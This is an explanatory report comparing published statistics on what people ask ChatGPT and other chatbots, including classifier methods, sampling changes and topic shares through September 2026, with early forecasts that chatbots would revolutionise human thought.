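# What people ask AI chatbots in everyday life, and how this compares with the predicted intellectual revolution

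## How chatbots spread and how their use is counted

An AI chatbot is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types. The best known is ChatGPT, which the San Francisco company OpenAI released in November 2022. Its rivals include Google's Gemini, Meta AI, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude. Soon after ChatGPT's launch, prominent writers predicted that chatbots would change human thought as much as the printing press did. Hundreds of millions of people have since started using chatbots, and they ask about things as ordinary as a homework problem, a sore throat or what to make for dinner. How far this everyday use supports the prediction depends on what people ask and how often, which is hard to measure.

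A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train the model on a huge collection of text from websites, books and other sources by having it predict each next token, usually a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Each poor prediction leads to a small adjustment of the numbers. Engineers then train the model further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its own answers, so that it responds to requests. When a person sends a question, the model computes the probability of each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

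This procedure is not specific to any subject. The training text includes algebra lessons, medical leaflets and recipes, and the model uses the same calculation to continue all of them. Older software needed a separate design for each job, such as tick boxes for a symptom checker or an ingredient search for a recipe site. A chatbot needs only a request in words, which can be vague, misspelt or very specific. The model also works from earlier messages, so a cook who finds there are no eggs can say so and get a different recipe.

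This convenience makes chatbot use harder to study. Researchers can tell what a visit to a recipe site is about from the site itself, but people use ChatGPT for all kinds of things, so a person or a machine has to read the text to find out the topic.

### Growth since 2022

OpenAI usually measures use by weekly active users, meaning people who have sent at least one message in the past seven days. There were about 100 million in November 2023 and more than 200 million by August 2024, according to company statements that the blogger Willison (2024) gathered from the press. Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) reports that the number was 500 million in March 2025 and reached 700 million at the start of August.

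*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, gives the fullest account of these years. It reports that in July 2025, 700 million users, or around 10% of the world's adults, were sending 18 billion messages a week, counting only users' prompts and not the replies. The average user sent about 26 messages a week, fewer than four a day. Newsio's daily total is higher, at over 3 billion messages against roughly 2.6 billion, because it includes the business and education plans that the paper left out.

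David Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author of the paper, has compared this growth with Google's. Google took eight years from its public debut to reach a billion searches a day, while ChatGPT took less than two to reach a billion daily messages (Harvard University, 2025). The comparison slightly favors ChatGPT because chatbots invite follow-ups more than search engines do, and each follow-up counts as another message.

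Growth continued through 2026. OpenAI announced around 900 million weekly users in February (eWeek, *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge*, 2026) and more than a billion at the end of July (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). The company had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025, seven months earlier (The Next Web, *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*, 2026). The latest figure is 1.2 billion, from OpenAI's summary of its September developer conference, *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, estimates that roughly one in twelve of these users pays.

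However, OpenAI's user figures can count the same person more than once. In December 2026 Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) drew attention to a footnote in the working paper. OpenAI counts people who sign in by their login, and people who do not by a cookie, a small file that a website leaves in the browser to recognise it later. Someone with separate accounts for work and home counts twice, as does someone who opens ChatGPT without signing in on a phone and then on a laptop. There is no reliable public estimate of the number of distinct people, and it is unclear whether OpenAI still counts in exactly this way. Sharing lowers the count, since a couple with one account count once, but the total is probably too high. Even if a quarter of the 1.2 billion were duplicates, 900 million people would remain.

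### Who the users are

Judging by their first names, most of the earliest ChatGPT users were men. OpenAI does not ask users their gender, so its analysts match first names against lists that link names to genders and exclude those that are not typically masculine or feminine. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* calls this method a best approximation. About 80% of active users in the first few months had typically masculine names, according to a passage from the working paper quoted in Belshaw's *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*. Typically feminine names then rose from 37% of classifiable names in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

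That small feminine majority has lasted, but it is a worldwide average, and countries differ widely. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) lists Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia among the countries where users with feminine names most clearly send more messages than users with masculine names. Users with masculine names lead by the most in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali.

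Adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of all adult ChatGPT messages in the data behind the 2025 paper, based on the ages users declared. Deming had expected young people to be heavier users but told Harvard University that "the scale is surprising". In the first quarter of 2026, users under 35 still sent the largest share of messages, but the share from those over 35 rose, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026).

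OpenAI reported that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Since July 2023, the fastest relative growth has been in Africa and Asia. Relative growth tends to be higher from a low base, and the poorer countries are catching up from far behind. In OpenAI's ranking of countries by messages per head, Haiti rose nine places in a single quarter to reach 82nd, and Tanzania rose six to reach 96th. Austria rose from 15th to 11th.

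By 2026, more than half of active users were writing mainly in languages other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic.

### Messages, conversations and people

The economists found that people under 26 sent nearly half of the ChatGPT messages, but The Independent mistakenly reported that they made up around half of all users. If young adults send more messages each, they can account for half of the messages while being much less than half of the users. Figures on the subjects people raise with chatbots can be misread in the same way, because researchers can count messages, conversations (threads of messages and replies) or people.

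An invented example shows how far apart the three can be. Suppose ten people use a chatbot in one week and send a total of 180 messages in 48 conversations. One person sends 90 messages, all about chess, in three conversations of 30 messages each. The other nine never mention chess. Each of them sends ten messages in five conversations of two messages each, and one of those conversations is about train times.

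| Subject | Share of messages | Share of conversations | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 50% | 6% | 10% |
| Train times | 10% | 19% | 90% |

In the table, chess accounts for five times as many messages as train times, but nine times as many people ask about train times as about chess. Which count to use depends on the question. The share of messages measures traffic, so it is the natural figure for a company that pays for the computing. Someone who wants to know how common a habit is needs the share of people, which can't be calculated from the share of messages without knowing how the messages are spread among users. The share of people also depends on the period, since more people will have asked about train times at least once in a year than in a week. Because one person can raise many subjects, shares of people can add up to far more than 100%.

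People use chatbots more as they get used to them. OpenAI followed a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026 and found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. A count of messages therefore gives more weight to experienced users than to newcomers.

A topic's share "of messages" also depends on how the messages are sampled. For the 2025 paper, the economists drew conversations at random and then picked one message at random from each. For the monthly figures it now publishes as Signals, OpenAI samples evenly from all messages, and it acknowledges that the change causes "some variations in reported shares". With the ten invented users, the older procedure would put chess at about 6% and the newer one at 50%. The real gap is presumably much smaller, but part of a topic's apparent growth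 between the paper and a later release may come from the change in sampling.

### Sorting the messages

OpenAI's researchers had billions of messages to sort, too many for people to read, so they used a classifier, a language model with written instructions for sorting messages into categories. They read none of the messages they studied. A program first removes names and other identifying details and cuts the link to the user's account. The classifier then receives each message with up to ten earlier ones from the same conversation, because a message such as "and without eggs?" is unclear on its own. It returns a label from a fixed list, such as "practical guidance" or "seeking information". To check the classifier, the researchers compared its labels with human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users had agreed to share them for research.

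The counts depend heavily on how the labeling instructions are worded. A man who asks what to cook for his diabetic father is asking about food, health and family, but if each message can have only one label, two of those subjects won't be counted. Two companies with different lists of labels could publish quite different shares from the same messages without either making an error.

The results also depend on which messages reach the classifier. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which now runs to September 2026, covers only accounts that individuals manage for themselves. It omits company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, so it probably understates business and technical use. It also excludes users who have said they are under 18, users who have opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, and all deleted conversations. The lack of teenagers is a large gap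 for subjects such as schoolwork. Embarrassing subjects may also be undercounted if people delete those conversations more often, but the published totals provide no way to check this.

### The kinds of evidence

Company records are the messages that a provider stores and its own staff or partners analyse. They capture what people actually typed, on a vast scale, but only for one provider's service and only as totals. Opt-in panels, whose members agree to share their conversations, let outside researchers read the text itself, but only from people willing to share it. Surveys and interviews rely on self-report, which is what people say about their own use. They can reach non-users and estimate shares of people directly, as the Pew Research Center does when it asks Americans whether they have ever used ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues warn that there are reasons to expect bias in such answers;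 people forget, and some uses are easier to admit to than others. Posts on online forums describe the uses that people found worth telling strangers about, which need not be the common ones. In experiments, researchers give a chatbot to some participants and withhold it from others. Experiments provide little evidence of what people ask on their own, but they are the most direct way to find out whether the answers help people.

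## What people expected chatbots to do to human thought

The best-known forecast about chatbots and human thought is *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, published in The Wall Street Journal in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. It was written by Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, the dean of MIT's college of computing. They predicted that generative AI (software that produces new text, images or other material) would transform human thinking as nothing had since the invention of printing. Other writers expected chatbots to tutor children, advise the sick or end the college essay, and some scholars have compared AI with electricity or with government bureaucracy.

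### The comparison with printing

Kissinger and his co-authors begin with printing, which let scholars share findings quickly and repeat one another's work. In this account, the scientific method grew out of that exchange and gradually undermined the medieval, religious picture of the world. Knowledge accumulated one step at a time, and others could test and teach each step.

Generative AI starts with the answer. A chatbot is trained on more text than anyone could read, and it answers within seconds without showing the user the steps behind the answer. According to the paper, engineers can't see those steps either, because training produces a compressed representation of all that text and nobody knows exactly why it has the features it has.

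The essay concludes that AI adds to human knowledge but not to human understanding. Roughly, knowledge is having the right answer, and understanding is being able to explain why it is right. The two used to advance together, since scientists proposed an explanation, tested it and kept it if it passed. AI can provide knowledge without understanding. In one of the essay's examples, a biologist can now get the shape of a protein from a program without learning why the protein folds that way.

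Finally, "ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution" predicted that ordinary users, as well as scientists, would trust chatbot answers too much, an effect known as automation bias. The answers are fluent and fast, and they have no identifiable author whose leanings a reader could judge. When Henry Kissinger and his co-writers asked ChatGPT for six references on his thoughts about technology, it gave one real title, with the wrong date, and invented the rest. Kissinger was well placed to notice, but most people are not experts on what they ask about. The essay therefore called for teachers to train people in questioning AI, and asked whether people could learn quickly enough "to challenge rather than obey".

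According to the essay, breakthroughs on long-standing scientific problems had become "probable", and AI together with human reason would be a more powerful means of discovery than human reason alone. But critical thinking, writing and design skills might wither to the extent that people relied on machines instead of their own brains.

This argument is least convincing when it infers that people will lose understanding because a chatbot's workings are hidden. An answer can be easy to test even when its origin is obscure. A cook can taste a soup made from a chatbot's recipe, and a mathematician can check a proof line by line whether a person or a machine wrote it. People in the age of print also took most of what they knew on trust, including the dose on the medicine bottle. A chatbot's hidden workings matter most when the user can't quickly check the answer, such as whether a chest pain is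 harmless. In such cases, much depends on how readily people defer to the chatbot.

The essay's complaint that ChatGPT gave no citations is also out of date. Chatbots now often search the web and link to the pages they find, although the links help only readers who open them. Another passage uses quantum theory to suggest that observations by machines might alter reality, but the main argument doesn't depend on this.

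Kissinger was worried about AI well before chatbots appeared. In *How the enlightenment ends*, published in The Atlantic in 2018, he traced his interest to a conference talk about a program that would soon challenge the world's best players of the board game Go. Arts & Letters Daily (2018) summarized the article as contrasting the Enlightenment, which began with philosophical insights spread by a new technology, with AI, a technology in search of a philosophy. His worry began with a machine that could beat experts at one very hard task, and five years later he and his co-authors extended it to a product that anyone could ask about anything.

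Some readers took the 2023 essay to be gloomier than it was. Within days of its publication, Roger Berkowitz, who directs the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College, wrote in *The New Human-Machine World* (2023) that once AI "knows things", people will be at the mercy of knowledge systems they cannot understand. The original essay had left open whether people would learn to push back.

In *We are an information revolution species*, the historian Ada Palmer (2023) argues that information revolutions have been normal for twenty generations and that none came all at once. Gutenberg was printing bulky Bibles around 1450. Pocket books followed forty years later, and networks of pamphleteers and news riders twenty years after that. Palmer expects AI to move faster. Still, if printing is the right comparison, four years into chatbots we are only at the equivalent of about 1454, when few people could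 have guessed how the press would change religion or science.

Scholars have since written about the comparison itself. Logan (2025) asks in the title of one work whether artificial intelligence will bring about an intellectual revolution as profound as the Enlightenment.

### Essays, tutors and medical advice

Several other early forecasts were about particular uses. Stephen Marche's *The College Essay Is Dead* came out in The Atlantic on December 6, 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. Marche, a writer who used to teach Shakespeare, described the essay as the way "we teach children how to research, think, and write" and expected AI to upend that tradition completely. He gave a B+ to a paragraph about learning styles that a British professor had produced with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and said it read like filler, as most student essays do.

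Marche guessed that universities would need ten years to respond. Students would take two years to figure out the technology, professors three more to realise that students were using it, and administrators another five to decide what to do. The early stages went much faster. Kissinger and his co-authors wrote in February 2023 that students were already cheating on exams with ChatGPT, and a month later Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said he knew "a lot of teachers" worried about essays.

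Marche's prediction is narrower than his headline suggests. If writing essays teaches people to think, students who have a chatbot write theirs may not learn that skill unless teachers find another way to teach it. He also thought language models might help scholars date old texts, identify their authors and fill in damaged passages.

Gates was more optimistic. In *The Age of AI has Begun*, he wrote that he challenged OpenAI in mid-2022 to build a model that could pass an advanced high-school biology exam. He expected this to take two or three years, but within months he watched the model get 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right. Then someone asked it what to say to a father with a sick child, and Gates thought its answer was probably better than most people in the room would have given.

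Many of the uses Gates predicted were practical. People would ask a personal agent to handle scheduling, messages and shopping. In poor countries, patients who never see a doctor would use AI to decide whether they needed treatment. Within five to ten years, software would adapt lessons to each pupil and detect when the pupil was losing interest. He also expected AI to speed up medical research dramatically. *Bill Gates says the ‘age of A.I. has begun’* (Prakash, 2023) highlights his warning that AI could reduce inequality or make it worse.

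Gates did not think the systems of 2023 were reliable enough for all of this. He warned that a chatbot asked about a trip might recommend hotels that didn't exist, but he expected developers to fix most such problems in less than two years.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar mix of predictions in *The Intelligence Age*, a September 2024 essay. Children would have virtual tutors in any subject and language, and assistants would soon do jobs such as coordinating a person's medical care. Later, AI would bring "scientific progress across the board". News coverage, including *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (Morris, 2024), concentrated on his remark that AI surpassing humans could be "a few thousand days" away. If he meant two or three thousand, that would be between early 2030 and late 2032. Altman had a commercial reason to be hopeful,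 since OpenAI sells ChatGPT.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman described how great change and ordinary life could go together. He wrote that "wonders become routine", so people who are amazed that a program can write a good paragraph soon wonder when it will write a good novel. He thought 2026 would probably bring systems capable of new insights, and AI systems did produce new mathematical proofs that year. He also thought that in the 2030s people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. On this view, people living through a successful revolution would still use chatbots for ordinary tasks such as making dinner.

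That makes the forecast hard to refute. If both excitement and boredom fit it, we can't test it by the public mood and have to look at the more specific predictions about medicine, education and science.

### A social technology or a normal one

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, instead of accepting the view that a chatbot is a new kind of mind whose answers people must either challenge or obey. All of these technologies let people use what others know without meeting them. A market price, for instance, condenses the knowledge and wishes of thousands of buyers and sellers into one number. It leaves out nearly all the detail, but a shopper can act on it.

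A language model does something similar with text. The paper, written by researchers in political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, gives the example of someone asking a chatbot for help with a job application. That person is really dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers. A request for a lentil soup recipe likewise draws on many cooks.

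Farrell and colleagues trace a chatbot's answer to many people's writing, whereas Kissinger and his co-authors saw no particular author behind it and called the process that produced it inhuman. Two of the first group, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, add in *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that researchers with the right access can trace an output back to individual source texts. Ordinary users can't do this, so they still can't tell whose writing an answer draws on.

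The crowd theory predicts that a model trained to do well on average should give its most accurate everyday advice in common situations and its least accurate in rare or entirely new ones. Its advice on a common cold, for example, should be better than its advice on an unusual disease. The paper also raises the concern that the models could make culture more uniform, but suggests that people could design systems to bring out different perspectives.

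Farrell and colleagues do not expect small effects. They point out that print helped bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, and say it is too early to tell whether large models will matter as much. They also think AI could speed up science if researchers find imaginative ways to use it. Their paper is less persuasive on the limits of the technology. It describes large models mainly as tools for summarising and rearranging what people have written, which fits recipes and cover letters better than new proofs. The 2026 essay places AI in a "Long Industrial Revolution" that began two centuries ago, and acknowledges that its focus on language models plays down scientific uses such as protein folding.

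Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on how slowly technologies change institutions. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) uses "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can control, not something like a separate species. The paper also counts electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. According to Aalborg University's summary for students, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold gradually over decades.

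They distinguish a new method from its use. Researchers first invent something, such as a language model. Companies then build products with it, people try these out, and finally people and organisations change how they do things. In his slides on the subject, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products, since a test of a model's abilities doesn't show whether a product is useful. Chatbots went through the early stages very quickly. But the average user sends only a few messages a day, which people can do without changing much else.

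*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the online forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because a slow start is compatible with both a normal technology and an extraordinary one.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing much more casually, made room for both possibilities. His first weekly roundup of AI news, *AI #1*, appeared in the same month as the Kissinger essay and had a section headed "Mundane Utility", his phrase for the practical good that AI does now. It became a regular heading, and it covers more than everyday tasks. The entry in *AI #50* mentions reading ancient scrolls and playing blitz chess. Mowshowitz also writes at length about the danger that AI will destroy humanity. He uses the heading to sort the week's news, and he doesn't treat a long list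 of uses as evidence that AI will stay harmless or minor.

### What people did with the telephone

People have surprised the promoters of a communication technology before. In *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité*, the sociologist Claude Fischer (1990) studied the history of telephone advertising in the United States. The promoters saw the telephone as a descendant of the telegraph and assumed that people would also use it for short, important messages. They had not designed it for gossip, but customers used it that way, and Fischer credits them with making the telephone a sociable device despite the industry's resistance.

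According to a summary by the University of Houston, advertisers recommended the telephone for news, urgent messages and ordering groceries, while companies complained about frivolous calls. The companies recognized the demand for social calls only in the 1920s, although there was evidence of it by 1909. Smithsonian Magazine's *Texting Isn't the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* describes a survey from that year in which one phone company's manager classed 30% of calls as "idle gossip", lasting seven and a half minutes on average. If the other calls averaged three minutes, a figure invented here for illustration, gossip took up just over half of all talking time.

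According to a column quoted in LIRNEasia's *ICTs and loneliness* (2012), people typically use new technologies for "what they have always wanted to do". Fischer's *America Calling* supports this. He concludes that the telephone did not radically alter how Americans lived, and that they used it to pursue their existing ways of life more vigorously.

The makers of chatbots did not misjudge their customers in this way. Gates and Altman predicted tutoring, medical advice and help with errands, and chatbot companies have never told people to stop asking frivolous questions. Kissinger and Schmidt predicted a new Enlightenment when the public wanted everyday help such as recipes, but Kissinger did not make chatbots, and Schmidt had left Google's parent company years before. Companies can also find out what their customers are doing without waiting decades, because a classifier can sort a large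 sample of messages.

More importantly, a telephone carries what another person says, while a chatbot composes the reply. Two sisters who gossip by telephone get each other's opinions, just as they would in person. If one of them asks a chatbot whether to forgive the other, some of the advice comes from software. People can therefore use chatbots for very old purposes and still change how they make up their minds. The comparison with the telephone is a good reason not to guess people's habits from experts' hopes, but it doesn't show how those habits will affect people.

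### Four claims to test

The forecasts seem to contain four testable claims, each of which could be true without the others. For example, someone who asks a chatbot only about recipes and rashes might still come to defer to it, and science might speed up while most people's thinking stays the same.

1. People will use chatbots mainly for intellectual inquiry. Readers can easily get this impression from the Kissinger essay, whose authors tried ChatGPT out on arms control and Russia's role in Europe, not on dinner or a sore throat. But they never predicted that the public would ask the same sort of thing, and Gates and Altman plainly expected practical requests. Records of use can test the claim, provided that researchers first decide what counts as inquiry. A question about why bread rises could be science or cooking. If the claim turns out to be false, this will count against a popular reading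 of the forecasts more than against the forecasts themselves.

2. Users will defer to chatbots instead of questioning them. Kissinger and his co-authors feared this but did not regard it as inevitable. Accepting a correct answer is not a sign of undue deference, so the informative cases are those in which the chatbot is wrong. Experimenters can include errors on purpose and see how many people notice, and whether those people would have done better with a search engine or with no help.

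3. Mental skills will weaken. This could mean that adults lose abilities they already have or, as Marche's argument suggests, that students never acquire them. Either way, researchers need to test people without the chatbot, after a period of use, and compare them with similar people who did not use one. An essay written with help shows what the person and the software can do together. Short experiments may also miss a decline that takes years.

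4. Discovery will speed up. Kissinger and his co-authors, Gates and Altman all predicted this. Narayanan and Kapoor raised the opposite possibility in a 2025 post entitled "Could AI slow science?", listed on the website of *AI as Normal Technology*, whose subtitle refers to a "production-progress paradox". More papers need not mean more progress, so the test is whether AI leads to results that experts can confirm and that people would otherwise have reached much later or not at all. Totals of ChatGPT messages are little help here, because a few hundred researchers could make a great many discoveries without showing up in the statistics of a service with a billion users.

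## What company records show people asking

The first of these claims, that people will use chatbots mainly for intellectual inquiry, can be checked against company records. The most detailed records are for ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of its use, while programming and self-expression made up small shares. In OpenAI's later figures, which run to September 2026, the same three topics still lead, but work and writing make up a much smaller share of messages than they did in 2024.

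### How a message becomes a statistic

The 2025 paper used about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication on web marketing. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the sample as 1.58 million messages, and OpenAI gave a figure of 1.5 million conversations in its announcement. With samples this large, chance hardly affects the percentages, but they depend heavily on how the classifier sorts the messages.

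A man whose landlord won't repair the heating might ask ChatGPT what his rights are, then type "ok, put that in an email". If the economists' program picks this second message, the classifier labels it using the first as context. Separate labels record whether the message is likely to be part of someone's job, whether the user wants information, a finished product or neither, and which of 24 topics fits best. The classifier has no information about the man's occupation or schooling, so the labels depend on the text. It should label this message as not work, a request for a finished product, and personal writing. If the program had picked his first message, the same conversation would have counted as a request for information.

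The economists' comparison with human labels on WildChat is a sensible but imperfect check on the classifier. People who know that researchers may read their messages may write less about debts, illnesses and quarrels, so the comparison is less informative about how well the classifier handles those subjects.

OpenAI has published the classifier's instructions, with sample questions for nearly every label, and some of the boundaries are surprising. A request for anniversary gift ideas counts as creative ideas, part of practical guidance, but a question about what to do for a tenth anniversary counts as relationships and personal reflection. A request for tips on reducing stress is health advice, while a message that only mentions feeling worried also goes under relationships. Slides and spreadsheets count as multimedia, along with pictures. Schoolwork falls into at least three categories: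 explaining derivatives is tutoring, solving an equation is technical help, and producing an essay on Abraham Lincoln is writing.

Despite its name, the largest part of the "practical guidance" category is tutoring, for which the sample questions include how black holes work and what caused the French Revolution. The category also includes household problems such as flat tires and dirty floors.

### The topics in the 2025 paper

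This table gives the main shares that Chatterji and colleagues reported, averaged over the whole period. It leaves out several smaller labels.

| Topic | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| **Practical guidance** | **28.3%** |
| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2% |
| How-to advice | 8.5% |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 5.7% |
| Creative ideas | 3.9% |
| **Writing** | **28.1%** |
| Editing or critiquing the user's text | 10.6% |
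| Translation | 4.5% |
| **Seeking information** | **21.3%** |
| Specific facts | 18.3% |
| Products | 2.1% |
| Cooking and recipes | 0.9% |
| **Computer programming** (part of technical help) | **4.2%** |
| **Relationships and personal reflection** (part of self-expression) | **1.9%** |

The classifier has no label for intellectual inquiry, but the table allows a rough estimate. If every tutoring question and question of fact counts as inquiry, including the sample question about which song contains a certain line, inquiry makes up 28.5% of messages. Some inquiry falls under other labels, such as summaries and calculations, but these are too small to bring the total near half. So adults did not use ChatGPT mainly for intellectual inquiry, at least by share of messages, though they did use it for that on a large scale. The table does not measure how much they learn from it.

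A small share can still represent many messages. Recipes made up only 0.9% of messages, but at the July 2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, that would be about 160 million a week. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%, which would be about twice as many, but that share is far from the first place that therapy and companionship took in a well-known ranking based on online posts.

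In more than half of the writing messages, people asked ChatGPT to edit, critique or translate text they supplied. Marche's essay describes a different use, in which a student has a machine write the whole paper. But the records don't show who wrote the supplied text, and a student could paste in an essay from another chatbot and ask for a more natural style.

### Asking, doing and expressing

The economists also sorted messages by what the user wanted. "Asking" messages seek information or advice, to know more or decide better. "Doing" messages request that ChatGPT produce something, such as a rewritten email, a table or some code. "Expressing" covers everything else, such as a remark that the user had a good day. OpenAI classed 49% of messages in the 2025 data as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing.

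The distinction between asking and doing depends partly on phrasing. In the published examples, a manager who wants to know how to create a quarterly budget counts as asking, while one who wants a project timeline in a table counts as doing, though both may paste the reply into a document. About 90% of messages seeking information were asking, as were about 70% of those seeking practical guidance. About 80% of multimedia messages were doing, and technical help was evenly split.

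Doing is more common at work, where it made up 56% of messages, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If work accounted for about 30% of all messages, as OpenAI announced, doing must have made up about a third of the rest.

The economists reported that asking messages were "consistently rated as having higher quality" than the others, in a passage that Search Engine Journal quotes. OpenAI takes this as a sign that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor. But the ratings came from an automated classifier and users' feedback, neither of which tests whether the advice was right. Users can see at once that a rewritten email is clumsy but may never find out that advice about a rash was bad, so asking could earn better ratings than doing even if the answers were no better.

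### What changed by September 2026

OpenAI released version 3.0 of Signals, its regularly published data on ChatGPT use, on October 26, 2026. The data covers a million messages a month, which a classifier sorts using the same instructions as in the 2025 paper. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, examines all 24 spreadsheets. The last row of this table is 100% minus the other four rows.

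| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% | +2.0 |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% | −12.7 |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% | −8.9 |
| Multimedia | 2.0% | 8.8% | +6.8 |
| Everything else | 24.3% | 37.1% | +12.8 |

Practical guidance has been the largest topic on ChatGPT in every month since March 2025, mainly because writing's share shrank. The share for practical guidance has barely changed. If writing had stayed at 34.1%, it would still be the largest topic by six percentage points.

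Even the two-point rise may be partly seasonal. Tutoring goes up and down with the school year, and the comparison runs from July, when many students are on holiday, to September, when many are back in class. Comparing the same month in different years would be fairer.

"Everything else" consists of requests for information, self-expression and messages that the classifier could not place. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that one message in five is now a request for information, about the same share as for writing. That leaves roughly a sixth of all messages for self-expression and unclassified messages combined. Self-expression covers small talk, games and role-play as well as personal problems, so this share doesn't show how many people confide in ChatGPT.

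Multimedia use has grown because OpenAI keeps improving the product. After it released a new image generator in April 2026, multimedia rose to 7.8% of messages overall and to more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

In the year to June 2025, work messages to ChatGPT grew 3.4-fold and other messages eightfold, so the total grew nearly sixfold. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages over about the same period, according to Search Engine Journal, but on those figures the number of writing messages still nearly quadrupled.

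Work's share of messages also fell, from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. The economists grouped users by when they signed up and found that more than two thirds of the first year's growth in non-work use came from changes within these groups. Most of that growth therefore came from the same people finding more personal uses for ChatGPT, rather than from newer users with different interests. Older users may have contributed a little since then. People aged 65 and over tripled their share of messages, but only to 2.7%, too little to explain much of the 19-point fall.

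### Why the two series do not match

The 2025 paper and Signals both show the share of non-work messages rising, but their figures seem to conflict. In the paper, the share rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. In version 3.0 of Signals, it rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026, as Rijo (2026) points out in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*. Comparing the final figures from the two sources would suggest that personal use declined after 2025, although it rose within Signals.

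The non-work figures are most likely lower because of the change in sampling, since Signals gives long conversations more weight than the paper did. If work conversations typically have more messages than personal ones, a larger share of the same traffic will count as work under the new method. OpenAI has not published the conversation lengths that would confirm this. It also restated its figures for earlier months when it raised the sample from 300,000 messages to a million.

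In the paper, seeking information rose from 14% to 24% of messages in about a year, which looked like a threat to search engines. The increase is smaller in the new data, according to Southern. The safest way to measure changes over time is to compare only figures from version 3.0.

The data leave out company accounts and Codex, which also affects the trends. When a programmer who used to paste errors into ChatGPT switches to Codex, that work no longer appears in the data, and neither does an accountant's work once the firm buys a company plan. Some of the fall in technical help and work use must therefore come from people moving to other products, but the published figures don't show how much.

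Besides minors, Signals leaves out people who refuse to let OpenAI train on their messages, and it is hard to guess how leaving them out affects the results. They may value privacy more than other users or have more sensitive matters to discuss, so they could well ask different things about health, money and relationships.

### Are people turning from asking to doing?

OpenAI reported in August 2026 that "asking" was still the largest category of ChatGPT use outside work, where most messages now come from. The same post said AI was "moving from something people ask to something they put to work", and gave as evidence that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. That figure compares two settings and doesn't show a change over time.

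Earlier figures show the opposite trend. The economists found asking and doing about equal in mid-2024, but a year later asking had risen to just over half of messages and doing had declined. If doing had stayed at 56% of work messages and a third of the others, as in the 2025 data, the fall in work's share from 51.6% to 32.2% would also have cut doing from about 45% of all messages to about 40%. The growth of image-making, most of which is doing, could have made up much of that loss. So the figures OpenAI cites don't establish a general turn from asking to doing among individual users.

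Data on work use do little to support OpenAI's slogan either. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) introduces figures for nearly 100 countries on 165 work activities from O*NET, an occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of American work messages in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while "interacting with computers", which includes programming, fell from 11.7% to 6.7%. Both shares moved in the same directions in Germany.

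The largest activity was making decisions and solving problems, with 21.6% of American work messages. This O*NET category is broader than its name. According to the codes in OpenAI's data dictionary, it includes editing documents as well as making legal decisions and diagnosing faulty equipment. Since editing is so common on ChatGPT, some of these messages were probably just requests to edit a document.

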